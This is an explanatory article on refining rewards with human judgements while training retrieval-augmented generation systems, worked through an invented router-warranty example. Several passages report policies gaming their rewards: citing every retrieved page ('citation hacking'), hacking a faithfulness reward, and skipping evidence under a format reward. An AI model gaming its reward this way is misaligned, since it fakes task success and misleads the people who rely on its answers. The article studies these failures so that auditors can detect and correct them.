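# Human-in-the-loop reward refinement for retrieval-augmented generation systems

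## The training loop and where a human correction enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question and then answers it. Developers can train parts of a RAG system by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, which can be wrong. In human-in-the-loop reward refinement, people judge the system's current outputs, and the reward is changed to fit their judgements while training continues. For RAG, this is mostly a proposal. Much of the relevant evidence comes from language models that don't use retrieval, or from experiments in which a program replaces the human judge.

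### One question through the system

Suppose a customer asks a router maker's assistant how long the warranty on her model lasts. The retriever, which fetches candidate documents, turns her question into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with a stored vector for each document. In *Engineering the RAG Stack*, a review of RAG designs, Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi (2026) write the comparison as an inner product, score(q, d) = f_q(q)ᵀ f_d(d), where f_q and f_d are the models that encode the question and the document. A reranker then reads the question together with each candidate, which is slower but more accurate than comparing vectors, and keeps the best few. In their two-stage design, the retriever passes on 10 to 50 documents and the reranker keeps 3 to 5. The generator, a language model, uses the question and those documents to write an answer, such as "two years" with a citation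 to a passage.

Training adds two steps after the answer. First, a scoring rule gives the answer a reward, perhaps 1 if it contains the reference answer "two years" and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. The rule is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what people want and can differ from it. The customer wants the right figure for her own router and a passage that confirms it, but the rule only checks whether the answer contains "two years".

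Researchers have trained nearly every part of the chain as the policy. *Learning from What You Retrieve* (2026) trains the retriever with rewards from a reranker, changing only how the system encodes the question and keeping the document index frozen. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the reranker, which picks documents one at a time. A language model answers from those documents, and the reward measures its answer against a reference. The policy can also be a model that rewrites the user's question into search queries. *DeepRetrieval* (2025) groups the rewards for such models into retrieval measures such as recall (the share of relevant documents found), the quality of the final answer, and mixtures of the two.

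An ordinary RAG system retrieves once and answers once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a search agent as one that chooses when to search, what to search for and how to use the results over several steps. Search-R1, as described in *RECON* (2025), alternates between reasoning and calls to a search tool, and its task reward depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. Rewarding the final answer is typical. According to *SmartSearch* (2026), earlier work on search agents relied mainly on one reward for a correct answer and another for correct formatting. People may have written the reference answers in these set-ups, but nobody judges the outputs during training.

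The choice of policy determines which component a human correction changes. A person who marks an answer about a warranty as unsupported is judging the combined result of retrieval, reranking and generation. If the policy is the reranker, that mark changes which documents it selects next time, even if it had selected the right page and the generator misstated its contents.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

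Word-matching breaks down when a good answer can take many forms. The usual remedy is a reward model, a model that developers train on judgements so that it predicts the reward of new outputs. Often the judgements are comparisons between two answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training fits the model to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large when the model gave the loser a much higher reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Because the formula uses only the difference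 between rewards, adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

Designers also choose what to assign the reward to. *DMA* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reranker as its policy. It collects comparisons of answers but assigns the reward to the lists of documents used to generate them.

Reward models built for general use have trouble with RAG outputs. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) found limitations in the 45 it tested on 1,485 preference pairs, which included cases involving precise citation, conflicting documents and when to decline to answer. It described building a reward model specifically for RAG as an open challenge.

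### From a reward to an update

The training algorithm determines how far a single human correction reaches. Two algorithms dominate this literature.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the policy using each output's advantage, which is how much better the output did than expected. A second network, the value model, is trained alongside the policy to estimate the expected result. PPO raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, and it clips each change to limit how far one batch of examples can move the policy. A penalty called the KL term grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, commonly the model before reinforcement learning.

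Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and measures each against the rest:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In an invented example, the policy writes four answers to the warranty question, and the automatic rule checks for "two years". A person then opens the citations and finds that the second answer cites the warranty page of a different router. That page does not support the claim, so the person changes the answer's score to 0.

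| Answer | Automatic reward | Advantage | Corrected reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Two years", cites the right page | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2. "Two years", cites another router's page | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3. "One year" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4. "Three years" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The correction lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.25 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.43. Although the person corrected only the second answer, all four advantages change, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and whatever the second answer loses, the other three gain. The first answer now gets a much stronger push upwards, which is welcome, but the third and fourth get a weaker push downwards, although they are exactly as wrong as they were. The training signal also no longer separates an answer that is right but badly cited from one that is false, since a score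 of 0 or 1 cannot record the difference.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO's estimate varies with the size of the group, the diversity of its rewards and the way the standard deviation is computed. The table uses a standard deviation that divides by the number of answers, four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for a sample, changes the figures to +0.87 and −0.87 before the correction and +1.5 and −0.5 after it, but the pattern is the same.

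A group whose answers all get the same reward gives the policy no signal about the task. If the person had rejected the first answer too, every reward and every advantage would be 0. (Implementations put a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also all 0 if a lenient rule passes all four answers, but if a person then rejects one, its advantage becomes −1.73 and the others rise to +0.58. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, filters out questions on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If that filter runs on the automatic score before a person reviews the answers, it removes the groups in which a correction would have made the most difference.

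Under PPO, the same correction has a narrower effect. It directly changes the second answer's advantage and affects other answers mainly through the value model, which learns to predict lower rewards.

With either algorithm, overwriting one score affects only one batch. The rule that looked for "two years" is still in place, so the next answer that cites the wrong page will score 1 again unless the correction also changes the rule or reward model that produced the score.

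### Refinement and one-off labelling

Human feedback in language-model training has a better-known form, which collects its labels once. The two practices differ on three points.

| | One-off preference labelling | Reward refinement |
|---|---|---|
| When people give their judgements | Once, before the policy trains | Repeatedly, while the policy trains |
| Whose outputs they judge | Those of an earlier version or another model | Those of the current policy (on-policy outputs) |
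| What happens to the reward afterwards | It stays fixed | It changes in response to the judgements |

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe ChatGPT's training as learning a reward model from human feedback and then optimising the policy against it, which fits the left-hand column. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the name alone doesn't determine which column a system belongs in, since developers can repeat the cycle with fresh labels, and Retzlaff and colleagues write of multiple rounds of improvement. The approach they call human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is closer to the right-hand column, because human input arrives during the agent's learning and leads to repeated updates. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Reward refinement belongs to the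 learning phase, and also to deployment if the developers let a live system go on learning.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO with a fixed set of pairs counts here as one-off labelling, because training never uses people's judgments of the policy's newer outputs.

A fixed reward model does not adapt as the policy changes. A reward model fitted to last month's answers has to score this month's, which may go wrong in ways that no judge has compared. Long training against it can raise the reward while true quality falls (over-optimisation). The original GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* already retrains the reward model as the policy improves, using a replay mechanism to keep older examples in the mix. The algorithm does not specify who supplies the new labels; in reward refinement, people supply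 them.

Many RAG systems use human feedback without changing a reward. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) stores users' written corrections in a second index and adds the relevant correction to the prompt when a similar question arrives. On 30 trivia questions, the average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. The test questions derived from the same material as the feedback, and a language model graded the answers, so the gain is mostly evidence that stored corrections help with related questions. *FLAIR* (2025) describes a system used by thousands of Microsoft engineers that turns feedback into stored indicators and uses them to reorder the retrieved documents. In tests with both synthetic and real feedback, accuracy improved by 22% on questions the system had seen and by 10% on new ones. Both methods are useful and probably take fewer resources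 than retraining, but they are not reward refinement because no policy learns from a corrected reward.

### From a proposal in 2023 to a review in 2026

Few studies have carried out reward refinement on a RAG system, though its components are not new. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues used rewards from human feedback in 2021 to improve an agent that browsed the web. Much of the later work it lists turned to synthetic supervision and composite scores.

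In *RRAML*, Bacciu, Cuconasu and colleagues (2023) explicitly proposed using users' feedback to train the retrieval side. Their design has a retriever, a language model that writes the prompt, and a large model that answers. The large model is a black box behind a commercial interface, so they use reinforcement learning, which can train the other two parts without access to the large model's internals. The system computes the reward from users' comments on the output and penalizes the retriever if its documents lead the large model to invent things. For tasks with no clear expected output, Bacciu and colleagues would bring in crowd workers or a company's own experts.

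The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It says that the method "proves to be effective in many applications", but follows this with a hypothetical example of a company assigning staff to projects. It also doesn't discuss how often people would have to give feedback or what happens when they disagree.

*Pistis-RAG* (2024) uses a ranker that supports online learning and reorders material according to users' feedback, and Bai and colleagues later trained a reranker on human comparisons in a live service. A 2026 review by Wampler and colleagues, which covers work from 2018 to 2025, still places RLHF for RAG among the field's "frontier challenges". Its main example, a framework called RAG-Reward, relies on automated annotation of outputs from several language models. Elsewhere, the review treats human involvement as a safeguard and lists five arrangements: reviewing every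 output, reviewing only low-confidence outputs, reviewing a statistical sample, reviewing only critical decisions, and using a feedback loop for gradual improvement. It rates their effect on accuracy in words such as "highest" and "moderate", and it reports no measured result for a reward that people corrected during training.

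## Finding errors in the automatic reward

People have to know where a reward goes wrong before they can correct it. Each of the automatic rewards below can give a poor answer a high score or a good answer a low one. Most of the results come from RAG systems and search agents that researchers trained with these rewards. The audit proposed near the end combines checks that researchers have made separately.

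### Matching a reference answer

The simplest reward is exact match, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines as

R_EM = 1 if the normalised answer equals any normalised reference answer, and 0 otherwise

Normalising involves steps such as lowercasing and removing punctuation. If the only reference in the warranty example is "two years", the answer "24 months" scores 0. Exact match often rejects correct answers like this one. *s3* (2025), a paper on training search agents, reports a human study in which exact match accepted 15.8% of the answers that annotators judged correct, while the paper's own metric, Generation Accuracy, accepted 96.4%. Both figures cover only correct answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers each metric accepts.

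Word-level F1 gives partial credit. As *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines it, F1 combines precision and recall over the sets of words in the two answers, which works out as

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

When the reference is "two years", F1 gives the false answer "three years" a score of 0.5. It gives the true answer "two years from the date you bought it" 0.4, because the extra words lower the score. The evidence for preferring F1 to exact match is thin. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that one system's comparison in favour of F1 was a side experiment with a single random seed.

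Matching scores can also mislead developers who use them to monitor training. In a question-answering experiment in *SanSi* (2026), exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6 during one training run because the answers had become twice as long. A grader counted 37.0% of the answers as correct before the run and 37.5% after it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, add a little credit for finding the evidence. Their system, AutoRefine, summarises the retrieved documents after each search, and its reward has three levels:

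- F1, if F1 is above 0
- 0.1, if F1 is 0 but the summaries contain every word of the reference
- 0, otherwise

The paper's text describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but its formula gives the F1 score. With a 3-billion-parameter model, AutoRefine averaged 0.405 exact match on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.336 for the best baseline. The extra credit still depends only on word matching. A summary that mentions "two antennas" and "five years of updates" contains both words of the reference answer "two years", so the false answer "one year" would earn 0.1. The correct answer "24 months" would earn 0.1 at most. A wrong answer of 19 different words that shares only "years" with the reference scores 0.095, so it could score higher without that word.

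### Counting and judging citations

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, give a common formula for citation recall:

R_cite = (supporting documents that the answer cites) / (all supporting documents)

Someone has to label the supporting documents in advance. The rule then checks whether the answer cites them anywhere, but not which claim each citation accompanies. An answer that cites only a good page nobody labelled scores 0. An answer can also score 1 by citing every retrieved document, whatever it says about the warranty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and counters it with an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person) that penalises irrelevant citations.

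Other systems use a judge to score each claim. *DR Tulu* (2025) extracts the claims from an answer and scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages support it fully, partially or not at all. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge decides it doesn't need one. These scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a claim is fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the passage. A sentence that gives the right warranty period and then wrongly adds that water damage is covered could pass. The same paper's citation reward is 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format, where F1 measures citation quality, so well-formed citations to useless pages can still score 0.4.

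*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for answers, citations and refusals. A statement earns 0.5 for containing a reference answer, then gains 0.5 for a correct citation or loses 0.5 for an incorrect one. A true statement with an incorrect citation therefore scores 0, the same as a false statement. When the documents can't answer the question, the model earns the refusal reward only if its wording is close enough to a set refusal sentence, so a response like "These pages don't give the warranty period" may earn nothing.

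Sim and colleagues report two failures in opposite directions. One version of Llama 3.1 answered between 1% and 4% of questions before training. Afterwards it answered all 1,000 questions in one test set, although the documents held no answer to 705 of them. Models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers instead lost 6.2% in answer correctness on average. The researchers suspect that string matching marked down correct variants and that the strict reward taught the models to list only the one or two answers they were most confident about.

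### Rewarding the steps as well as the outcome

A reward for the final answer (an outcome reward) can't distinguish a bad search from a bad reading of a good page. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, argue that outcome rewards arrive too rarely, force the policy to finish a whole chain of steps before it learns anything, and punish correct early steps for a mistake at the end. Their system, ReasonRAG, scores an unfinished chain by completing it k times and averaging the results:

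Q = (1/k) × Σ v_i × α^(steps_i)

Here v_i is the correctness of completion i, for example its F1 score, and α is a discount that favours shorter chains. With α = 0.9 and two completions, one wrong and one that reaches "two years" in two steps, the score is 0.81 / 2, or about 0.41. Adding a step to the successful chain to check the router's model number lowers the score to 0.36. The formula therefore penalises a sensible check and rewards a lucky guess if it ends in the right words.

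ReasonRAG used GPT-4o to write its chains and F1 scores to supply the correctness values, with no human labeling of steps. It outperformed Search-R1 with about 5,000 training questions, compared with Search-R1's 90,000, but it also learned from a stronger model's work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of process rewards.

Designers can easily reward the wrong amount of searching. Lin and colleagues list a "retry reward" that grows with every repeated search, provided the format is valid, even if the search finds nothing. But *HiPRAG* (2025) warns that penalising searches can suppress retrieval the policy needs. Using a language model to criticise failed attempts doesn't remove the need for good references. In the *HindSearch* experiments (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of the gain from such critiques disappeared when the judge couldn't see the reference answer.

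The clearest measurements of the gap between right answers and sound reasoning come from Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*. They took published search agents trained on outcome rewards and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether the reasoning after each search actually used the retrieved evidence. These are some of the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence:

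| System (7 billion parameters) | Exact match | Reasoning that used the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.586 |
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.564 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.436 | 0.236 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.160 |

DeSA and Search-R1 have almost the same exact-match score, but Search-R1 used its evidence more than three times as often, so exact match is a poor guide to how a system uses its documents. The right-hand column includes incorrect answers, so it doesn't give the share of correct answers that had unfaithful reasoning.

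The format reward did the most visible damage. Across seven benchmarks, it raised average exact match from 0.431 to 0.436, while the share of final answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning fell from 0.808 to 0.150. When Zhou and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy went from one search to the next without discussing the documents, often until it hit the search limit and had to answer.

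To fix this, they added small rewards for faithful reasoning. With a reward for using the evidence, the faithfulness score rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match from 0.431 to 0.447. However, the same reward model supplied this reward and produced the faithfulness scores, so some of the faithfulness gain may reflect the model's quirks, although it agreed with one author's labels on 91 of 100 examples. When they applied the reward from the start of training, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433, which they interpret as the policy hacking the faithfulness reward.

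### Comparing the answer with and without its evidence

*CTRL-RAG*'s own reward needs no judge. It measures how much less likely the model finds its answer when one supporting document is missing:

E = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except d*)

R = E / √T if E is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The document d* is the supporting document whose removal lowers the answer's probability most, and T is the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words). If a nine-token answer has a log-probability of −2 with d* and −8 without it, E is 6 and the reward is 2. Models trained with this reward scored more than 3 points higher than their counterparts on a benchmark of faithfulness to documents.

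An answer can score well because it depends heavily on a document that is wrong. If a page marked as supporting is out of date and gives a one-year warranty, "one year" could score very well. Tan and colleagues call such answers "faithfully wrong". Conversely, a correct answer may score 0 if two pages both give the correct period, because removing either one changes little. Length also still affects the score. If every token contributes 0.5 to E, a 4-token answer scores 1 and a 16-token answer scores 2.

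To exclude wrong answers, Tan and colleagues rescale R to run from 0 to 1 within each group of sampled answers and multiply it by a correctness score. The rescaling sets the lowest R in every group to 0, so a correct answer can get the same score as a wrong one.

### A reward model without human labels

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model specifically for RAG on about 35,000 comparisons. They describe the training as RLHF, but the preference labels came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. For each prompt, they picked two of 12 language models to write responses, then used o3-mini to choose the better response based on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for one of the three datasets, attribution. Hallucination and comprehensiveness were given more weight.

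When o3-mini reviewed its earlier labels for 1,000 samples, it kept 97.3% of them, which shows that the labels were stable but not that they were correct. In a more informative check, people compared 100 pairs from each dataset using the same criteria and agreed with o3-mini on 81% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 300 pairs in total, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

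The reward model then matched o3-mini's labels on 84.3% of test pairs, but this doesn't measure its agreement with people. If its errors were independent of o3-mini's, this figure and o3-mini's agreement with people would imply that the reward model agrees with people on about 71% of pairs. After a policy was trained on the responses the reward model scored highest, people preferred the new version in 66% of 150 comparisons, close to the reward model's estimate of 69%. That is decent evidence of an overall improvement, but it doesn't identify the kinds of answer the reward model gets wrong.

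The criteria suggest where to look for errors. A thorough, well-cited answer drawn from an outdated warranty page could win because o3-mini was instructed to judge responses against the documents. A short answer such as "Two years [1]" could lose to a longer one on comprehensiveness, even though a customer might prefer it.

### Auditing the current policy

A rising reward during training won't expose these errors. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer open-ended medical questions and is not about RAG, compared two ways of scoring answers against a list of criteria. Scoring without penalties for incorrect content produced higher training rewards (0.780–0.802 against 0.751–0.753) but a lower average on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). It also produced longer answers, which the paper describes as consistent with reward hacking.

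People therefore need to read the outputs. For future work, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, propose having people review outputs that the reward model scores highly but that feel off to them, and then updating the reward model. Their own experiments used GRPO without retrieval to improve responses to adversarial prompts, and kept the reward model frozen.

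An audit needs two samples, because reviewing only high-scoring answers would miss good answers with low scores. Suppose the team generates 10,000 answers with the current policy. It draws 200 at random and another 200 from the top tenth by reward, then shuffles them together and hides the scores. Each judge sees the question, the answer and the documents, and decides whether the answer is correct and whether the cited passages support it. The reference answer stays hidden until the judge has decided, because an incorrect reference could bias the verdict. Judges make mistakes too, so their verdicts need checking.

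The random sample estimates how common each error is, but it contains only about 20 answers from the top tenth. The high-reward sample supplies enough of them to show what the policy is being rewarded for. In this invented result, a reward of at least 0.5 counts as a pass, and 120 of the 200 random answers passed:

| Disagreement | Random sample | High-reward sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Low reward, good answer** | | |
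| Correct period in other words | 15 | 0 |
| Proper refusal in unexpected words | 5 | 0 |
| Correct answer, outdated reference | 4 | 0 |
| **High reward, bad answer** | | |
| Cites another router's page | 8 | 24 |
| Cites every retrieved page | 3 | 19 |
| Wrong answer, outdated reference | 3 | 7 |
| Omits a condition the customer needs | 4 | 10 |

The reward matches the judges' verdicts on 158 of the 200 random answers, or 79%. However, 15% of the passing answers are bad, and the figure rises to 30% in the top tenth. The team should report the two samples separately, because pooling them would make bad high-scoring answers look more common than they are.

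Overall agreement is especially misleading when most answers are correct. In the data for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), 86.86% of the answers were correct, so a checker that approved every answer would have agreed with the labels that often without catching any errors.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) argues that false passes do more harm than false fails, because false passes reinforce wrong behaviour while false fails mainly slow learning. That paper uses PPO. Under GRPO, a false fail can do more than slow learning, because a good answer that scores 0 gets a negative advantage if another answer in its group passes.

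For the same reason, the audit should include some complete groups of answers to the same question. *CogEvol* (2026), which generates educational web pages, found that its reward averaged 0.54 on 128 pages where people's ratings averaged 0.25. If that gap were the same for every page, it would cancel out under GRPO, but ranking errors within a group would still affect training. *CogEvol* also used agreement with people to choose between judge prompts. A team that does this should set aside some audited answers to test the chosen prompt, because the prompt will tend to agree with people more on the answers used to choose it than on new ones.

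Repeating the audit later in training helps distinguish reward hacking from errors that were present from the start. If the share of answers that cite every page grows as the reward rises, the policy has probably learned to do this from the reward.

### Choosing the remedy

The reference answer is the easiest thing to test. If correcting the reference and recalculating the reward removes a disagreement, the reference caused it. In the invented audit, this test would identify the cases with outdated references. The team should then look for other questions that rely on the same outdated pages, since the audit found only those in its samples.

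If the reference was right, the team can try a better rule next. A rule can easily treat "24 months" as equal to "two years" or penalize an answer for citing every page. The team should run a new rule on all the audited answers, including those the old rule scored correctly, because a fix can introduce new errors. For instance, a penalty on the number of citations might lower the score of an answer that needs five sources. A rule could also check whether a page covers the customer's own router, provided the documents have reliable model numbers.

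Some disagreements will remain after both tests. Whether an omitted condition matters depends on the customer's situation, and the judges may recognise the omission without being able to write a rule that finds the next one. Continuing human input makes sense in such cases, and also when each audit reveals new kinds of error.

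## Choosing what people judge

A team that needs people to keep giving judgements must choose what to show them, such as a document or a whole answer, and what to ask for, such as a preference or a correction. The published results below cover comparisons of whole answers, written criteria and, in one case, numerical ratings. The discussion of the other options is based on reasoning about an invented example.

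### One bad answer, two possible faults

A customer asks how long her router's warranty lasts. The retriever fetches 20 documents, including the warranty page for her model, but the reranker puts that page seventh and passes only the top five to the generator. One of those five is the warranty page for a different router. The generator answers "one year" and cites that page, and the customer presses the thumbs-down button.

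The reranker caused this error, although a more careful generator would have noticed the wrong model number and declined to answer. The team would have received the same thumbs-down if the reranker had put the right page first and the generator had misread it. Training the reranker on that rating would then penalise a good selection. Even when the ranking is at fault, training on the thumbs-down only makes the reranker less likely to choose the same five pages, without identifying the seventh page as the one to promote.

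The team can separate the two faults by giving the generator the seventh page and sampling several new answers. If the new answers are "two years", the ranking was at fault. If they are still "one year", the generator needs correcting as well. But somebody first has to recognise the seventh page as the right one, which requires judging a document as well as an answer.

### Units and forms of judgement

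People can judge a single document, the list of documents passed to the generator, one claim with its citation, the whole answer, or a search agent's trajectory (its sequence of searches and other steps). They can compare two items of the same kind, rate one, edit it, or write a criterion for it. A team can also infer judgements from what users do, such as copying an answer or asking for a new one. In the table below, the first column gives the part of the system that each judgement can correct most directly, and the other cells give what it would leave unresolved in the warranty case.

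| Unit (part it can correct) | Comparison | Rating | Edit | Written criterion | Trace of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document (retriever or reranker) | Whether either page is good enough | How high the page should rank | Where the corrected page should rank | Which of the acceptable pages should come first | Whether she opened the page for its title or its content |
| Document list (reranker) | Which page made one list better | Whether a page was missing or in the wrong place | Whether the generator can use the new list | How to order the pages that meet it | Whether she rejected the other pages or never saw them |
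| Claim and citation (generator) | Whether either claim is true | Whether 0.5 means partial support or an unsure judge | Whether the generator had received the better page | Whether a better page existed | Whether she opened the citation out of interest or doubt |
| Whole answer (whichever part is the policy) | Which claim or document decided the choice | Which fault lowered the score | Whether the right page was missing or misread | Whether ranking or writing broke the criterion | Whether she asked again because the answer was wrong, unclear or too long |
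| Trajectory (search agent) | Which step decided the choice | Which step lowered the score | Whether the later steps still make sense after the edit | Whether meeting the criterion would have changed the answer | Whether she stopped the search because it was wrong or slow |

A comparison shows only which answer the judge prefers. If two answers make the same error, such as both saying "one year", the judge picks the better-written one and the reward model learns nothing about the error. Ratings let the judge mark both answers as bad, but one judge may give 0.4 to an answer that another would give 0.6.

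An edit can help correct more of the system than the first column suggests. Suppose a support agent changes "one year" to "two years" and replaces the citation with the right page. The system's log shows that the reranker ranked this page seventh, so the team gets a correction for the reranker as well as a better answer for the generator. If the agent changes only the number, the original ambiguity remains.

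Traces of use, such as copying an answer, take no extra effort from anyone, but rewarding them can reinforce errors. The customer might copy "one year" into an email because it looks right. This shows that she found the answer usable, but she had no way of knowing it was false.

Judging documents one at a time doesn't show how well they work together. Five near-identical copies of the right warranty page might each earn a high rating, but together they leave no room for the page on exclusions. Judging an agent's whole trajectory can also reveal mistakes made before reranking. If the agent searched for "router warranty" without the model number, even a perfect reranker might have had no useful documents to rank.

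### Comparing whole answers: WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems trained reward models on people's comparisons of answers with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, taught GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to search Bing, open pages, quote passages and write an answer from its quotes. The model first imitated about 6,000 recorded sessions of people using the same browser. Raters then compared pairs of its answers in several steps:

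1. They read each answer with its references and rated how trustworthy the sources were.
2. They marked how well the references supported each claim and how relevant it was.
3. They compared the two answers on points such as unsupported information and coherence.
4. They gave a verdict on overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Raters did no research of their own. They checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim.

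Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final verdict. They merged "better" with "much better" and treated a tie as a 50% chance that each answer was the better one. They also trained the model to predict some of the detailed marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons. For much of the project, raters could skip most of those marks on 90% of the comparisons, which may have limited what the model could learn from them.

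The policy handled both searching and writing, so a single reward at the end had to train both. The researchers found that the writing accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward than the searching, although it took far fewer steps. They therefore had the policy write 15 extra answers from the same references after each browsing session, which roughly halved the number of sessions needed. Differences in reward among those answers can come only from the writing, so they give the policy a cleaner signal about how to write but none about which page to open.

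In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) narrowed what people judged to a claim and a word-for-word quote from one page. Their system, GopherCite, sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search, so it never learned to search. Raters saw two answers and decided whether each was a plausible reply, whether its quote was enough to convince them that the whole claim was true, and which answer they preferred.

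GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Like the raters, it received the claim and the quote but not the rest of the documents. Unlike WebGPT's reward model, it also learned from the raters' judgements of whether answers were supported. Half of its training loss came from predicting which answer raters preferred and half from predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

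The GopherCite team completed four rounds of this cycle on short factual questions and two more on questions that need explanations. In each round, people rated outputs from the best current models, and the team retrained the generator and the reward model on the growing data. The new models then produced the next outputs. GopherCite is therefore an early case of reward refinement in a RAG system, done in separate rounds, although the reported results don't show how much the repetition added.

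Neither design would have let raters find the seventh page, because they didn't see the search results that the system didn't use. They could still have noticed that the quote came from the wrong router's page and marked the claim as unsupported. Both papers also warn that a system can pick a convincing quote and leave out evidence against it.

A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

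### Training the policy or picking the best sample

A reward model can improve a system without reinforcement learning. The system writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Both teams compared this method with training the policy against the same reward model.

In WebGPT, people preferred the policy trained by reinforcement learning to the imitation model in 58% of comparisons. When the imitation model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, people preferred that answer to a single one from the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

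GopherCite's results give the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Before reinforcement learning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8 (of 64) | 66.9 (of 16) |

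Reinforcement learning raised the quality of first answers by about 10 points on both sets. Picking the best of 64 answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning raised quality by about 30 points on the short questions and 21 on the other set. The sets have only 115 and 121 questions, so the 90% margins of error are 6 to 8 points either way. The smaller differences are therefore uncertain, including whether reinforcement learning helps or hurts when the system picks from many answers.

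Both papers suggest that training made the policy's answers less varied, leaving fewer good alternatives to pick from. Nakano and colleagues add that their reward model was trained mainly on imitation and best-of-several outputs, so its weaknesses may have been easier to exploit during reinforcement learning. Their system also benefited from retrying the search, since each attempt could visit different pages.

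GopherCite's method could work around the bad ranking. It showed the generator one search result at a time, in turn. If the seventh page was in the set, at least one answer would come from it, and the reward model could select that answer without any change to the ranking. But the reward model would have to score a quote about the right router above an equally fluent quote about the wrong one, and the system would have to write many answers to every question, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning needs to write only one.

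### Written criteria

For short factual questions, many recent search agents learn from an automatic check of whether their answer matches a reference answer. For long reports, many systems now use a rubric, a list of written criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. According to *DR Tulu*, concrete criteria reduce the effect of the judge's biases and make scores more consistent between runs.

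Models often write the criteria too. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, an LLM judge scores each synthetic criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward includes their weighted average. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches the topic before it writes the criteria. Policies trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed Search-R1, which was trained on far more, but the systems also differ in other ways. Criteria written by GPT-5 led the policy to cover more points on search tasks, while those written by Gemini gave the most balanced results across search and expert reasoning.

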